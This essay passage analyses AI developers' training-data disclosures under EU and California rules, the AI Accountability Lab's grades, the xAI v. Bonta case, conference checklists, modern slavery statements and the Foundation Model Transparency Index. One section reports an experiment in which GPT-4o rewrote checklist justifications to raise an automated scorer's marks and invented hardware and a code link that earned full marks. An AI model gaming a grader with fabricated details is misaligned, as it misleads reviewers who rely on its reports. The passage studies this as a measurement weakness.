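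**Crawling.** OpenAI named its crawler, GPTBot, and linked to a page with the crawler's identifiers and internet addresses. This disclosure is substantive because a site owner can use it to block GPTBot through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers should avoid, and to look for past visits in the site's own records. Those records would show whether GPTBot visited, but not whether OpenAI used the pages for training.

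In the domain field, OpenAI listed kinds of site without naming any domains: academic, patent and other technical repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, community and general-interest sites, and regional portals. The mention of document-sharing services is slightly informative, because not every developer would consider them among its most important sources. News is the Commission's first example of a type of website, but OpenAI did not mention it in any of its answers about crawling. A newspaper can't tell whether news sites supplied little of the data or OpenAI counts them as "general-interest".

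**User data.** OpenAI answered "no" to training on users' interactions with the model itself and "yes" to using data from its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex. The "no" rules out little data, because few users could have interacted with GPT-6 Astra before its release, and the "yes" covers people's earlier ChatGPT conversations. Maynard regards this field as one of the most informative in the template. In the filings he compared, OpenAI and Meta said they used such data, while the developers of three open models, Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3, said they did not.

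**Synthetic data.** OpenAI named GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as models that generated training data for GPT-6 Astra. No other developer could have copied this answer into its own summary. A researcher who finds an unusual error in GPT-6 Astra can check whether any of the three older models makes it too. The answer is still incomplete, because OpenAI did not say which version of GPT-5.6 it used, and there are at least three (Luna, Terra and Sol). It also mentioned specialised models of its own and from third parties without naming them.

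OpenAI's answers to the template were most specific about facts that outsiders could already observe or would probably guess. GPTBot, for example, identifies itself to the sites it visits, and people would expect a company to use its previous models to help train the next one. The answers were vaguest about sources that competitors could copy or rightsholders could challenge. This fits the cost model from the previous section, except that the penalty is a fine instead of a lost point.

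### One company, two starting dates

OpenAI's two documents give different dates for the start of data collection. In the California document, OpenAI says it began collecting data for its systems in about 2018. In the EU document, it dates the crawling for GPT-6 Astra to "approximately March 2013 – May 2026". OpenAI's founders set up the company in December 2015, so it cannot have run a crawler in 2013.

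OpenAI does not explain either date, but both statements could still be true. The 2013 date might refer to the oldest pages in the collection, or to an archive that someone else created and OpenAI later acquired. OpenAI might also have included the dates of Common Crawl snapshots, even though the template puts those in another field. The 2018 date might refer to when OpenAI's own staff began collecting.

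The difference in scope between the documents doesn't resolve this. The California page covers all the systems OpenAI offers in that state. If those systems include GPT-6 Astra, the company-wide starting date should be no later than the date for that model, unless "collecting" means something different in each document.

GPT-6 Astra's web data probably includes some material from 2013, meaning that either the pages or the copies are that old. The California date is therefore not evidence that OpenAI never had a copy of a blog deleted in 2016. Readers cannot conclude that GPTBot was running in 2013 or that OpenAI gave false information to either government. They also cannot conclude that much of the data is old, because a single page from March 2013 would make the EU date correct.

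The two size figures, "trillions of tokens" and "more than 10 trillion", are compatible. The EU figure is a little more informative because it gives a definite minimum and covers only text. OpenAI also named its crawler and its three older models in the EU document but not on the California page. The EU's more specific questions probably explain some of this difference, though the domain field shows that specific questions do not always get specific answers.

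### Thirty-nine summaries

OpenAI's way of answering the domain question is typical. On 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. The researchers evaluated 38 of the 39 summaries they could find. By their preliminary count, they could find no summary for another 20 models that needed one.

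The researchers used 242 weighted questions to compare each field with the Act and the Commission's guidance. They graded each summary for transparency (how clearly and completely the provider supplied the required information) and usefulness (how well people could understand and act on that information). Most summaries received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Methodology* that a C starts at 50 per cent and a D at 25.

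These grades depend on which fields Blankvoort and colleagues judged most important, and they acknowledge that their weights are subjective. They also generally assume that a provider's statements are correct unless the summary contradicts itself. The finding about domains does not depend on the weights or on that assumption, because anyone can check a summary for website names. The AI Accountability Lab goes further and concludes that most providers are trying to "box-tick" their way out of their obligations. The summaries are weaker evidence for this claim about motive than for claims about what companies wrote.

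Several of the problems would make the summaries hard to use. Most providers named Common Crawl without giving the version. Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them almost by accident. OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. It had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers could not tell whether Luna's was meant to cover both.

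Developers seem to have published more summaries because enforcement was approaching. In March 2026, seven months after the obligation began, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. All three had published summaries by August. Part of the increase also came from new models, since developers have until 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

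The number of summaries continued to grow. A later version of the AI Accountability Lab's table, *GPAI Training Transparency*, counts 80 summaries and 46 models without one. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary that the researchers could find, but the later table also includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

IBM and Writer scored 95 and 72 in the 2025 transparency index, yet several of their recent models, including IBM's Granite 4.1 and Writer's Palmyra X6, are on the lab's list of missing summaries. The list is preliminary, and the index scored earlier models. Even so, a company can apparently answer a long voluntary questionnaire in detail without publishing an easily found summary under the EU law.

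### Where developers differ

In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) gives a crawling period of March 2024 to July 2026, which is much shorter than OpenAI's 13 years. The owner of a site that closed in 2023 can infer that Anthropic's own crawling for this model probably didn't include it, although an older Common Crawl snapshot might. Anthropic's description of the content is much less useful because it rules out almost nothing. It says that Anthropic's crawlers may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data".

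In the domain field, Anthropic begins with kinds of content, just as OpenAI begins with kinds of site. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* finds Anthropic's description of the crawlers adequate, but notes that Common Crawl is the only individual dataset Anthropic describes. The lab points out that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments. A list of domains might have helped show whether Reddit was among Anthropic's largest sources, but the summary gives no such information.

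Other developers' summaries had different gaps. Google used one document for a whole family of models, even where the models and their training differed significantly, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate summaries for models in the same family. Mistral did not name its crawler, so site owners cannot use the summary to block it. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, but did not say whether it had used them for the model the summary covered. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

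The AI Accountability Lab grades show a wide range between developers:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

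In their March article, Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can write good summaries, well-funded companies can too. This is persuasive for dataset names, links and versions, which are easy to add, but less so for domains. According to Maynard, the developers of Apertus and SmolLM3 reported doing no crawling of their own and having no commercial licences, so they never had to answer the hardest question. Their good grades show that a developer can complete the template well when its data comes from public collections, but not how burdensome it would be for a company like OpenAI to list the domains it crawled.

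### The developers' case

Developers can fairly say that the EU rules allow much of this vagueness. The preamble to the AI Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed". The European Commission did not require developers to state what proportion of their data came from each source. It asked for little about licensed data because rightsholders already know their own agreements. It also let developers leave private datasets unnamed unless their use is publicly known. OpenAI is following these rules when it withholds its partners' names.

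Some critics blame the Commission for this. Open Future, which had proposed its own template, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission replaced precise figures for the size and composition of datasets with broad ranges. A developer that ticks "more than 10 trillion" has answered the size question correctly, even if readers learn little from the answer.

Trade secrecy is a stronger argument for withholding domains. A list ranked by amount of content would show competitors where a successful developer found its data, including sources they might have overlooked. It would also help rightsholders decide whom to sue. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that the required disclosures may inadvertently create legal exposure for providers. However, one stated purpose of the summary is to help rightsholders enforce their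 rights.

The Commission had already considered trade secrets when it wrote the template. It says it required specific details only where people needed them to exercise their rights, and it still required the list of domains. A company that thinks the Commission struck the wrong balance can argue for changing the rule, but a list of site types doesn't meet the current one. The Commission also recommends, but doesn't require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a domain that is not on the list. OpenAI's summary doesn't mention offering this.

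The AI Office decides whether the answers comply. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August 2026 that the EU's AI regulators had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission had also contacted developers that had published no summary. OpenAI released the GPT-6 Astra summary a week later, nearly four weeks after the AI Accountability Lab had publicly criticised the missing domains. The summary still gave kinds of site instead of naming domains, so the omission was probably deliberate.

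xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 to challenge the disclosure requirement itself, three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported xAI's argument that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, takes its property without compensation, and is too vague for a company to know what it must disclose. It says even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

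California replies that the summaries are factual product information, which states have more freedom to require than other speech. It argues that they help people compare systems and judge where biases or limitations might come from. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, supports greater transparency in its brief. Its page about the brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that laws like California's can end large technology companies' control over information about their systems.

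On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the disclosures as likely commercial speech, which courts protect less strongly, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in effect, and the appeal concerns only whether to suspend it for xAI until the courts decide the constitutional questions.

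California's defence of the law may make it harder for the state to demand better summaries. Its lawyers argue that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. This narrow reading strengthens the state's case against xAI, but if the state later told OpenAI to name its datasets or their owners, OpenAI could cite the same reading to refuse.

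## How people answer checklists that count: evidence from research and company reports

Only a few dozen AI developers have answered a transparency index or published a training-data summary, so it is hard to tell general habits from individual cases. Two older kinds of disclosure give researchers far more answers to study. Since 2019, leading AI conferences have required authors to complete a checklist about what their papers report, and Australia has required large companies since 2020 to publish annual statements about modern slavery in their operations and supply chains.

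The conference checklists matter to authors because reviewers can see them. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a paper about AI agents that handle email, reproduces the official instructions for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The organisers reject any paper without a checklist and ask reviewers to treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation. "Yes" is "generally preferable" to "no", but authors may answer "no" with a good reason. As in the incentive model above, authors can gain from giving the preferred answer even if readers learn nothing from it.

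### Explaining a "no"

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected the checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025, a major conference on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. Each checklist has 23 questions, for a total of 73,922 responses. Five of the 23 are parent questions, such as whether the authors ran computational experiments. The other 18 ask for details, such as whether the paper reports the computing budget. Authors who answer "yes" to one of these must point to the relevant section of the paper, and those who answer "no" must explain why. Authors who choose "not applicable" don't have to write anything.

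In the conference's main track, 2,074 "no" answers required an explanation. Authors left 213 explanations empty and wrote ten words or fewer in another 721. Jinnath and Zhao count both groups as poor or bad-faith answers and put them at 44.9 per cent of the total.

Word count is a crude test of quality, as examples in the paper's appendix show. "The artifacts are used with their original license" is a reason for not discussing licences, but it would count as a failure because it has only eight words. An explanation about using Grammarly for small corrections passes with 11 words, and would fail without the word "small". Empty explanations are better evidence of low effort, but they make up only about a tenth of the total.

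Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge this limitation but still recommend a minimum word count for future checklists. Authors could meet it by padding their answers. They could expand "Not applicable to our work", one of the study's examples of a brief answer, to "This particular question is not applicable to the work that we present in this paper", which has 15 words but adds no information. A minimum would also penalise good short answers, such as IBM's training compute figure in the AI transparency index, 5.66 × 10²³ FLOP.

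Contradictions are a sign of carelessness regardless of length. Authors who say they neither used nor created any datasets, code or models contradict themselves if they also say they documented them. The paper's abstract reports such contradictions in 6 per cent of checklists, but its detailed results give 15.5 per cent in the main track (281 of 1,809) and 18.1 per cent in Findings, the conference's second track. Jinnath and Zhao do not explain the difference. The form contributed to the contradictions because it didn't disable the detailed questions once an author answered "no" to the parent question.

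The question about potential risks had one answer that required no work, "not applicable". In the main track, 53 per cent of authors did not say that they had discussed the risks of their research. Only 223 answered "no", and about one in six of those left the explanation blank. The rest of the 53 per cent, roughly 40 per cent of all authors, must have chosen "not applicable". Some were probably right, but the form gave them no reason to think about it for long.

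Answering "yes" takes little more effort. Jinnath and Zhao found that some authors answered the question about risks by citing their "Limitations" section, although it covered only technical shortcomings. Jinnath and Zhao did not systematically check whether cited sections answered the questions, so it isn't clear how common this was.

### Answering "yes" to everything

The EMNLP 2025 data covers only accepted papers. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) also covers rejected ones, using 10,405 anonymous submissions to four NLP conferences in 2020 and 2021. The checklist at the time mainly asked authors whether their papers included information that other researchers would need to reproduce the results. Authors did not have to include it.

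Submissions with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. Careful researchers probably both report more details and write better papers, so this does not prove that the answers themselves helped.

Authors who answered "yes" to every question did worse than expected from this trend. They accounted for 664 submissions, about 6 per cent of the total, and their acceptance rates were between 3 and 10 percentage points below the average for their conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of them clicked "yes" throughout to get past a compulsory form. If so, reviewers seem to have judged the papers and not the number of boxes ticked. An index that adds up points does not include this kind of judgement in its total.

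Reviewers did not always reward the most useful disclosures. Authors said they had linked to their code in 45.9 per cent of submissions. On a five-point scale, reviewers rated these submissions 0.3 points higher for reproducibility than those without code. This was the largest gap for any item, yet the conferences accepted both groups at nearly the same rate. Authors who cared only about acceptance would have had little reason to prepare their code for others.

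Some authors also claim more than they have done. Magnusson and colleagues cite figures from NeurIPS 2019, where authors reported providing code for 38.8 per cent of submissions. The figure was 27.7 per cent when counting only cases that at least one reviewer had confirmed. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that self-reported checklists verify "intention, not execution". An author who invented a result could still fill in the form.

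### Improving the answer or the paper

Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, built a GPT-4 assistant that offered NeurIPS 2024 authors feedback on their checklists before they submitted their papers. For each of the 15 questions, the assistant compared the author's answer and justification with the text of the paper, then suggested improvements and gave a score. Authors used it voluntarily, and reviewers never saw the results.

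The assistant received 234 submissions and asked for improvements on at least eight questions in each. In a follow-up survey, about 70 per cent of the authors who replied said they would make changes. Of the 35 responses that described those changes, 14 were about improving the justifications in the checklist, and six were about adding details on experiments, datasets or computing resources. More authors therefore planned to improve their explanations than to give readers new information.

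Forty papers went through the assistant more than once, so Goldberg and colleagues could see how authors revised their checklists after receiving feedback. Authors changed at least one justification in 39 cases and at least one answer in 22. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Three authors changed their answer on error bars from "no" to "yes", which would be an improvement if they had also added error bars to their papers. But the researchers compared only the checklists, so they could not tell how much the papers had changed.

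They then tested whether someone could raise the scores without changing the paper at all. The experiment worked as follows:

1. They gave a second model, GPT-4o, the original justifications for the 234 submissions and told it to rewrite them without altering the papers.
2. The assistant scored each new version, and GPT-4o used the feedback to try again, for three rounds in total.
3. GPT-4o chose the highest-scoring version of each justification.
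4. The assistant scored the chosen versions and the originals three times each, which reduced the chance that a lucky score would decide the result.

Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. When the team read the new justifications, they found GPT-4o had sometimes invented facts. It described hardware that appeared in neither the paper nor the original checklist, and it made up a placeholder web address for the code. The assistant gave these answers full marks, even though it had the paper's text to compare them with.

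The experiment shows that an automated scorer can reward false or empty improvements. It does not show that authors at NeurIPS cheated, and they had no reason to, since the scores didn't affect acceptance. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4 and would probably be better at both inventing details and noticing invented ones.

### Evidence that reporting improved

Before conferences introduced checklists, AI researchers left out many of the details needed to reproduce their work. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* cites a survey of 400 papers from two large AI conferences, in which authors had documented only 20 to 30 per cent of these details. A checklist could therefore have done some good by reminding researchers to include them, even if many answered it carelessly.

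The checklist probably increased reporting. Magnusson and colleagues compared accepted papers from 2020 and 2021 with 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, which a team including Smith and Dodge had checked by hand for an earlier study. Reporting rose on eight of the ten comparable items. The later figures come from authors' answers about their own papers, so they are probably too high, and some of the increase may come from the change in method. Reporting then stayed almost flat across the four conferences, which suggests that the checklist produced an early gain and little further progress.

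At the two conferences that asked reviewers about the checklist, 17 per cent called it very useful and 60 per cent somewhat useful. At NeurIPS 2019, 74.4 per cent of final papers linked to code, far more than at submission. Part of the difference arises because only accepted papers have final versions, but many authors evidently did publish code that other people could use.

Better documentation doesn't guarantee that others can repeat a study. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), which reviews research on reproducibility in computational social science, notes that people often struggle to reproduce results even when they have the code and data.

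### Modern slavery statements in Australia

Companies have more to lose from candour than most researchers do. A retailer that describes forced labour among its suppliers may attract bad publicity, and one that names its suppliers may help its rivals. Australian law requires companies with annual revenue of at least A$100 million to report on the risks of forced labour and on what they are doing about them. When Monash University published the figures below, the law had no penalties for failing to comply.

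Monash University researchers grade the modern slavery statements of Australia's 100 largest listed companies each year. A company gets an A if it addresses at least 80 per cent of the reporting requirements. According to *More companies produce quality Modern Slavery Statements, with some room for improvement* (2025), the share of A grades rose from 3 per cent in the first assessment to 58 per cent in the fifth, while the share of Es and Fs fell from 23 to 5 per cent. The researchers found that companies described their supply chains, risks and checks on suppliers in more depth, so the higher grades probably reflect some new information.

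According to the Monash Centre for Financial Studies' *Modern Slavery Statement Disclosure Quality* page, the researchers revised their scoring method after the first year, which makes the starting figure less comparable with later ones. The grades also measure the statements, not how much modern slavery exists in a company's supply chain. Many companies list activities without saying what those activities achieved. The Australian Anti-Slavery Commissioner therefore asks, in *Monash's report on modern slavery statements shows improvements*, whether the gains reflect "real change for people or simply just better documentation".

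*Broken Promises* (Dinshaw, Nolan and colleagues, 2022) compared the first two rounds of statements from companies that bought clothing from China, gloves from Malaysia, seafood from Thailand or fruit and vegetables grown in Australia. The second round covered 95 companies, including three that scored zero because they had not submitted a statement.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
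| Average score | 37% | 44% |
| Failed to address every mandatory requirement | 77% | 66% |
| Failed to identify an obvious risk | 52% | 43% |
| Clothing companies buying from China that did not mention Uyghur forced labour | 75% | 72% |
| Showed some form of effective action | 27% | 33% |
| Gave evidence of responsible purchasing | 19% | 20% |
| Disclosed allegations or cases of modern slavery | 8% | 14% |

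Most of the improvement was in policies, staff training and supplier codes of conduct, which companies can introduce without changing how they buy goods. Purchasing practices barely changed. Some companies largely reused their first statement. But the share of companies that disclosed allegations or actual cases rose from 8 to 14 per cent. This is probably more than box-ticking, because such admissions can embarrass a company.

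The first statements also contained promises, and Dinshaw and colleagues found that companies had still not fulfilled 56 per cent of them in the second round. Some companies may have needed more than a year. The researchers relied on companies' written statements and did not visit factories or farms, so a company could have kept a promise without reporting it, or reported something it had not done. Even so, the researchers could follow up on specific promises only because companies had put them in writing.

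A much larger project shows why people find these statements hard to grade. For *AIMS.au*, Bora, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark which of more than 800,000 sentences from 5,731 Australian statements were relevant to each of the law's requirements. The requirement on what companies do to reduce risk had the most relevant text, but only about 20 per cent of the sentences in an average statement were relevant to it. Some of the rest answered other questions, but a reader who wanted to know what the company did had to search for it.

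Pairs of annotators also agreed least about these sentences, with an agreement score of 0.53, where 1 means both people marked exactly the same sentences. The score was 0.94 for the question about how a company consulted the businesses it controls. People agree more easily on whether a company covered a narrow topic than on whether a vague sentence describes a real action. Bora and colleagues found that here too, longer statements did not necessarily contain more relevant information.

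### Vague climate promises

In *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to tell precise climate commitments from imprecise ones. They used it to analyse 14,584 annual reports that large international companies published between 2010 and 2020, and measured what they call cheap talk by the balance between the two kinds of commitment.

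*How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives* (Leippold, Bingler and colleagues, 2022), an earlier working paper from the same team, reports less cheap talk where campaigns engaged directly with particular companies. Voluntary disclosure frameworks did not have the same effect. Companies with more cheap talk also tended to have faster-growing emissions, which suggests that the vague language was a warning sign.

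That link does not show why companies wrote vaguely. *Measuring climate credibility?* (2026) warns against treating heavy climate talk and rising emissions as proof of a broken promise. A company might have promised to reduce emissions per product and then sold more products. Investigators can use the combination to decide where to look, but they still have to compare a specific promise with what the company did.

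*Discourse vs emissions* (2025) used language models to study 828 American companies and found that 77.6 per cent made specific, verifiable climate disclosures. Among companies with no explicit climate commitment, 42.9 per cent did so. A report can contain both vague promises and useful facts, and a count of promises would miss companies that disclose useful facts without making a commitment.

Auditing seems to make disclosure more useful. *Climate disclosure in financial statements* compares what European companies write in their audited accounts with what they write elsewhere, where disclosure is mostly voluntary and unenforced. The climate information in audited accounts matched the companies' risks more closely, and it seemed to displace empty talk. Companies usually have to connect this information to something in the accounts, such as the value of a factory, which leaves less room for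 general statements.

### What carries over to AI developers

The blank explanations at EMNLP would not earn credit in the AI transparency index. Conference authors mark their own forms, but in the index, two people score each company's answers against a written requirement. They can reject a bare "yes", and they noticed when Google described its data too generally. They can also read every answer, because the index covers only 13 companies and 100 indicators. Australian officials receive statements from thousands of companies and cannot read each one as closely.

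Human scorers can also accept invented details, as the assistant did in the NeurIPS experiment. They usually have no access to a developer's training records, so they cannot confirm a detail that appears only in the developer's own report. The assistant had the paper to check against and still accepted hardware that the paper never mentioned. A large company is less likely than an anonymous author to invent a fact because it faces greater legal and reputational risk, but it risks much less by making true but uninformative statements.

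Feedback from scorers could have the same mixed effects on AI companies, which changed or clarified many answers after seeing their provisional scores in 2025. Given the NeurIPS results, it makes sense to compare the answers before and after feedback, because a company can get a higher score or write a longer answer without disclosing a new fact.

The early gains from research checklists are less likely to carry over to AI developers. Researchers often omit a detail because they forgot it or ran out of time, and a reminder can fix that. AI developers know that people want to see their data sources and compute figures, so when they leave these out, they usually do so on purpose. Australian companies are a closer comparison. Only 31 per cent of those Dinshaw and colleagues studied disclosed even the countries where their suppliers were based.

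The small number of AI developers also limits what their scores can show. Magnusson and colleagues could spot the weakness of all-"yes" checklists because they had 664 of them. In an index of 13 companies, one company writing a fuller report can noticeably change the average, and an apparent pattern may reflect the choices of only two or three legal departments.

Lack of time is becoming a weaker excuse for poor documentation. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model draft model cards, which are standard summaries of an AI model's purpose, training and limits, using the files and papers that developers had published for 48 models. Over half of the drafts were entirely correct, and most of the others had only minor errors. The quality depended mainly on whether the developer had published a paper about the model. Developers can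 now produce a complete-looking document with very little effort, but such software cannot fill in a compute figure or a data source that they have kept out of the files.

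## Whether index scores rose through boilerplate

The mean score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose by 21 points between the first two editions and fell by 17 in the third. A Goodhart effect could explain the rise if companies learned which sentences earned points and wrote them. But companies also published new facts and began submitting their own evidence, some companies left the index and others joined, and the scorers may have become more generous. In 2025, most of the questions also changed.

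According to the published figures, most of the 2024 rise in scores came from statements that companies had not made publicly before. Some of those statements were clearly substantive, but nobody has graded all of them for usefulness, so the share that was boilerplate is unknown.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Answers barely meet the requirements | Nobody has measured this across the index |
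| Boilerplate | Companies use similar wording | Answers became more alike in 2025, when the team first supplied samples |
| Boilerplate | Scores rise only on cheap indicators | False for 2024, when compute scores rose sharply |
| New facts | Companies give figures and names that outsiders could not find before | True for many answers in 2024 |
| Companies submit their own evidence | They earn points that a public search would miss | True in 2024 and 2025 |
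| Different companies | Scores change less among companies that stayed | Barely true in 2024, clearly true in 2025 |
| Different indicators | The same answer earns a different score | Impossible in 2024, likely in 2025, but nobody has rescored the old answers |
| More generous scoring | The same answer earns more under the same rule | Nobody has rescored the old answers |

Even a complete check of the first prediction would not settle whether scores rose through boilerplate. Writer rounded its 2025 compute figure to one significant figure, exactly the precision required, and the answer was still informative. Researchers would need to check both how closely an answer matched the requirement and what readers could learn from it.

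### The 2024 rise

The 2024 edition kept the same 100 indicators and written standards, so changes to the questions cannot explain the rise. The choice of companies explains little of it. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, and the six newcomers scored only about one point less than those eight.

Companies chose which model to enter in 2024, so they could have picked the one with the best documentation. Five of the eight returning developers entered a different model from the one the team had scored in 2023. The other three entered the same model. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Meta six and OpenAI one. Their average gain was also 19 points, which suggests that switching models did not drive the rise, although AI21 Labs accounts for most of that average.

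New information explains much more of the increase. The index team counted 233 new pieces of information, an average of 16.6 per developer, and found that they added 14.2 points to the average score. Without those points, the 2024 mean would have been about 44, seven points above the 2023 mean. About two of those seven points come from two companies leaving the index. The rest could reflect documents published between the editions, evidence that the 2023 search had missed, or more generous scoring. The published figures do not separate these causes.

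Some of this information was useful. The company Writer, for example, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia A100 processors for 74 days. It reported 910,000 processor-hours, 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP, 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and emissions equivalent to 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

These figures are specific enough for a reader to find a mistake in them, which would be impossible with an answer such as "we use large-scale computing resources". Running 1,024 processors for 74 days takes about 1.8 million processor-hours, twice the 910,000 Writer gave. The larger number fits the energy figure better. It implies about 450 watts per processor, which is believable if the total includes cooling. The smaller number would imply about 890 watts per processor, but Nvidia rates the chip at no more than 400.

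Other companies also disclosed substantive information. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2 and estimated the model's training emissions at 200 to 300 tonnes. The German developer Aleph Alpha disclosed that it directly employed all its data workers and that they worked in Germany under German labour law.

Some new statements were much weaker. Amazon mostly pointed to its existing user guide to explain how its usage policy and its policy on model behaviour fit together. It also wrote that it was committed to responsible AI and might ask customers for information or suspend their access, which most cloud providers could write too. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn an inaccurate tool for detecting AI-written text and so could not detect text from GPT-4. This is useful to a teacher who hopes to catch cheating, but it adds little to what the public knew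 about the model.

Boilerplate did not always earn a point. For an indicator about the people who had created the training data, AI21 Labs answered that "most of the internet-connected population is from industrialized countries, wealthy, younger, and male". The scorers rejected this answer, which would apply to any developer that trains on web pages.

Data labour, the work of people who write or label training examples, had the most new disclosures. The average score in this category rose from 17 to 50 per cent, largely because three developers said they used no data workers from outside their own organisations. The other 11 developers averaged 36 per cent. These percentages imply that this one statement earned each of the three all seven points in the category.

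The statement is informative, since a contractor could come forward and embarrass a company that made it falsely. But the index counted essentially one fact seven times. This could have added at most 1.5 points to the mean across all 14 developers, so it explains only a small part of the rise.

The boilerplate explanation fits the policy indicators best. Scores for policies on model behaviour rose from 23 to 69 per cent. The index team called this kind of disclosure "a relatively light lift" because companies mainly had to state whether they had a policy and how they enforced it. This increase and a smaller one on usage policies together added about two points to the mean.

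Compute disclosures added about 2.4 points, and most of them required measurements or estimates. Six developers gave new information about the amount of compute they used, four about training time and four about energy. A developer that wanted only easy points would probably not have started with these disclosures. Developers still tended to skip the harder questions within a subject. For example, 12 of the 14 described their model's risks, but only five had published an adequate evaluation of unintentional harms, and only four had published one of intentional misuse.

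The index team described its scoring in the first edition as generous. Scorers usually rounded up when an answer deserved half a point, and they could award a point to a company that explicitly said it did not share the information. This made it easier for boilerplate to earn points, but equally lenient scoring in both years would not by itself make scores rise.

The scorers may have become more lenient. In 2024, companies could argue for borderline points over several weeks of emails and meetings, compared with a two-week rebuttal period in 2023. Two scorers initially agreed on about 85 per cent of decisions in both years, but this doesn't rule out greater leniency, because both could have become more generous. Companies also lost some points under the new process. In 2023, the team sometimes gave credit for information that a company had not realised was relevant, but in 2024 a company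 that left such information out got no credit for it.

The newcomers' high scores are also relevant to the claim that the index changed companies' behaviour. In a 2019 audit that the index team cites as a model, Raji and Buolamwini retested three face-recognition systems that an earlier audit had criticised and tested two others for the first time. The three had become much less biased, while the other two performed about as badly as the three had in the earlier audit. This suggested that the earlier audit had prompted the improvements.

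The transparency index shows no such gap between returning companies and newcomers. The simplest explanation is that writing their own reports helped both groups, but the newcomers could also have prepared by reading the published indicators. Some companies told the team that they took part because customers had asked about transparency, so the index was not their only reason to disclose more.

### The 2025 fall

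Wan and colleagues scored nine companies that had also taken part in 2024. Seven of them lost points.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
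| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Index team |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |

The nine developers scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost six points on average, while the published mean fell 17 points. Most of the difference comes from the change in which companies were scored. The five developers that left after 2024 had averaged about 63 points, while the four that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

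The change in who gathered the evidence matters too. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The mean score for the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years went only from 56 to 54. Self-reporting mattered most for upstream indicators, which cover data, compute and training methods. For 59 per cent of these indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned the point, compared with 17 per cent of indicators about the model and 22 per cent of indicators about its use.

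The average for these seven companies was stable, but IBM and Writer made large gains while the other five lost points. The companies were also answering different questions in each year, so the stable average does not mean that they disclosed the same amount in both. Bommasani and colleagues had planned from the first edition to adjust the indicators as the field changed, which keeps the index relevant but makes it harder to tell whether companies have changed.

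OpenAI's 2025 report does not fit the simplest Goodhart explanation, that companies do whatever easily raises their scores. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider. In 2025, it again wrote its own report but left the provider out, although the name alone would have earned the point and people already knew about its partnership with Microsoft. It also disclosed less about how it enforced its usage policies. In 2024, it had described its human reviewers, automated classifiers and penalties for repeat offenders, while the later system card had little more than a line about refusing to generate some images.

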